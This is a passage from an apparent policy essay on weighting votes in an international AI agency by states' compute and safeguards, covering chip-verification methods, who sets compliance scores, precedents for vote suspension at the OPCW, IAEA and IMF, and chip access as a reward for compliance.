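| (A's share at the start) | 75% | 63.3% | 9.5% | 63.3% |
| Opens an old closed unit | 0 | +0.47 | +0.29 | +0.47 |
| Builds a safeguarded unit | +0.25 | +0.59 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Builds a closed unit | +0.25 | +0.12 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Retires a closed unit, or stops declaring it | −0.25 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.19 |

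On these figures, the combined rule is the best of the four for an agency that A is willing to join. It rewards opening an old site more than building a new one, penalises new closed sites, and lets A retire closed chips without losing votes. Its main drawback is that frozen weights still go out of date just as quickly.

But the agency can't tell whether A has retired a chip or hidden it. Hidden compute earns no votes under any of these rules. Under the plain discount, A loses a little by hiding a closed unit, because declaring it would have earned a fifth of a unit of weight. Under the combined rule, declaring a new closed unit lowers A's weight by 0.32 units, while hiding it leaves A's weight unchanged. The rule that most discourages building therefore also penalises honest declaration.

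A penalty could correct this if inspectors had a fair chance of finding what A hid. The agency would have to take away at least 0.64 units of weight for each hidden unit it found if the chance of finding it were one in two, and at least 3.2 if the chance were one in ten. The count from the past year would help with old chips, because inspectors would have a list of what A once owned and could ask what had happened to it, but the list would not cover chips A acquired later.

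### What inspectors can establish

All of these rules depend on what inspectors can find out. Two recent reviews rate the available methods, both using the researchers' own judgement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, while Avellar and Grunewald cover methods that could work within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald wrote mainly about catching companies that break American export controls, and a government that wanted to cheat would have more resources than a smuggler.

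| Question | Method | State of the method in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | On-site inspection | In use for export controls | Slow and costly; owners can stage fake equipment |
| Where is a chip now? | Timing its replies to known servers | Rough prototype; Nvidia is developing a version | Works only on installed, connected chips |
| Are there undeclared sites? | Satellites, power records, sales records | Works for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
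| What are the chips doing? | Classifying workloads | Works when operators cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against evasion |
| How much computation has a chip done? | Tamper-resistant meters on the chip | No working prototype | Years from wide use |

Counting declared chips is the easiest task, partly because inspectors needn't look at all of them. If 1% of the chips at a site are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with sales records, or use what Avellar and Grunewald call random return requests, in which the agency would name particular chips and their owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby office. A chip secretly held in another country would probably arrive late or not at all.

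Inspectors have to check that the hardware works. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced the missing machines with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A government seeking votes could try the same trick to claim chips it never owned.

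Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres of it. A cryptographic key inside the chip identifies it. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies. Making it seem closer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could do so with fast private fibre if the server allows for ordinary internet delays. They also warn that someone who took control of a server could fake the timings.

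The United States may soon require some form of location check on exported chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though Congress hadn't yet passed it. An agency that counted compute by location could use the same equipment, if other governments trusted checks that American law required and an American company designed.

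Finding undeclared sites is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single test of a program that searched satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, and the owners had not tried to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that disguised its sites might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

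Sales records help put an upper limit on how much compute could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips, 5% of the total, would barely change A's share of the votes but could more than triple E's compute.

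Verification is probably good enough to allot votes to large states, but it isn't good enough to show that a state keeps the rules. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 equivalents would hold about 0.03% of the world's compute, which is too little to affect any vote but enough for a training run that the MIRI researchers would prohibit.

Checks on declared chips would still make that harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state with a small secret site would also want to use its large, monitored clusters, because most of its compute would be there, and inspectors might notice that work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but an operator could disguise the training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data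 that enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors could check the operator's claims against it. Someone would still have to judge whether the work was allowed, and the method does not cover undeclared clusters.

Meters built into AI chips could eventually settle many of these arguments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each chip would have a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the main one had done. An international body would test a random sample of the finished devices. If it tested one in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

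Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. The UN's advisers found no agreement that they would work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected this to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. An agency that started now would have to base its scores on inspections, sales records and perhaps location checks. Those can show how much of its declared compute a state has opened to inspection, but they reveal much less about what the state does with it.

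### Who sets the score

It would be a mistake to let members use their ordinary weighted votes to decide what counts as safeguarded. Under the discount, A has 63.3% of the votes, so a simple majority rule would let it declare all its closed sites safeguarded and raise its share to 76.8%. If the decision needed two-thirds of the votes, A couldn't do this alone, but it could block any reduction in its score.

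Barring A from voting on its own score would help, but B would then hold 56% of the remaining votes. B could mark A down with the support of either C or D, and would have an incentive to, since it would gain part of every point A lost. If each state had one vote and A were still barred, B would need two partners to reach two-thirds of the four votes. This would be fairer to A, though small states that wanted American or Chinese investment might not vote on the evidence either.

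The agency could instead let its inspectors calculate the score from a published formula, and let members overturn it only if nearly all of them agreed. The World Trade Organization adopted a similar rule for trade disputes in 1995, under which a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear appeals. Even if A couldn't overturn individual scores, it could similarly disable an AI agency by holding up its budget or the appointment of its chief inspector.

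Governments can also dispute what a formula's terms mean. A data centre's operator might admit inspectors twice a year but refuse to let them attach monitoring equipment, and someone would have to decide whether the centre's chips counted in full. If one point of vote share is worth $1 billion over five years, each government has a strong reason to press for the definition that suits its sites, as IMF members have done with GDP.

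### What losing a vote has done

International organisations rarely change how many votes a member has based on its conduct, but some can suspend its voting rights. Syria is the best recent case. It joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013 to avert Western military strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more locations.

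In April 2021, after investigators found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before, according to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021). The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It passed by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, the German broadcaster DW reported. Another 57 members didn't vote, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that considered the penalty long overdue.

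If abstentions had counted, the majority would have been only 64% and the decision would have failed. Some governments were evidently willing to condemn Syria but not to take away its vote. Mexico and Cameroon, for example, supported the OPCW council's decision against Syria in July 2020, then abstained on the suspension. An AI agency that wanted to be able to suspend a member's vote would be wise to ignore abstentions, as the OPCW does.

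The suspension had little visible effect on President Assad's government, which kept denying that it had used chemical weapons. Inspectors reached previously undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the new government let the OPCW establish a permanent presence in Syria, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets.

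The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. According to Diplomat Magazine, the 2021 terms called for the full conference to restore them after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed a list of required measures. The council instead cited a "significant change in circumstances", while Syria still had weapons to destroy. The decision may well have been wise, because the new government was cooperating, but it was a political judgement, and governments that must judge compliance at an AI agency will want similar freedom.

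The prospect of regaining its vote may have encouraged Syria's new government a little, but it had much stronger reasons to cooperate, including its hopes of restoring ties with the West. Washington had announced only a day earlier that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the original suspension largely symbolic.

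The IAEA can also suspend a member that persistently breaks its rules. The Board of Governors must recommend the suspension, and two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference must agree. The agency seems never to have suspended a member for breaching nuclear safeguards. The Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and again in 2025, and Iran kept its vote both times. In 1994, the Board cut most technical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspections, and North Korea left the agency within days.

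The member that the IAEA came closest to suspending was Israel, for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981 rather than for breaching safeguards. A proposal to suspend it the next year fell short of two-thirds, so its opponents rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, which needed only a simple majority. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stopped taking part in the agency's work for several months. A member with a powerful ally may therefore be almost as hard to punish as the ally.

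At the IMF, suspending a member's votes requires 70% of the total votes, so the United States can't block it alone. The Fund suspended the votes of Sudan in 1993, Zaire in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2003, all for failing to repay what they owed. A missed payment is harder to dispute than a failure to comply with safeguards. Sudan and Zimbabwe got their votes back after about seven years, and Zaire after about eight. Zimbabwe made its largest repayments in 2005 and early 2006, when the Fund was considering expelling it, which suggests that it cared more about membership than about its votes.

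These countries had few votes to lose. Syria had one of 193 at the OPCW, and Zimbabwe had a fraction of 1% at the IMF. A would lose far more if an AI agency suspended it, so the threat might influence A even though it didn't influence them. But with 63.3% of the votes, A could block its own suspension under the IMF's rule. Under the OPCW's rule, the other four states could suspend A, but A, which has three-quarters of the world's compute, might then leave the agency.

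One advantage of a compliance score over suspension is that it allows small penalties. Governments that hesitate to take away a member's vote might accept a report that lowered its score by two points, particularly if some member lost points every year. No international body seems to have tried this, so there is no record of whether members would interfere with the scores.

### Paying in chips

The reward for compliance could be access to advanced chips rather than votes. In Belfield's proposal, certified states get this access, and governments could apply the same condition at home by preventing companies that refuse oversight from building up large stocks of chips.

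The threat of losing its chip supply would give a small state a much stronger incentive to comply than the threat of losing its votes. If all the votes are worth $100 billion over five years, E's 3.2% is worth about $3.2 billion. Replacing its two units of compute over the same period costs about $40 billion, and E presumably expects to get at least that much value from them, so losing its chip supply would hurt it over ten times as much.

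An agency could reward verified compliance with access to chips under any voting rule, including one vote per state. But it would have to limit how many chips a certified state could buy, or it would be rewarding compliance with more of the compute it might want to restrain. If votes were also weighted by compute, a certified state would gain votes by buying chips.

Chips would work less well as an incentive for the largest holder, the United States. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's advisers, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. American companies design most of those chips, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. The agency would therefore need American help to cut off almost anyone. With that help it could credibly threaten to cut off E, but it couldn't expect the same help against the United States.
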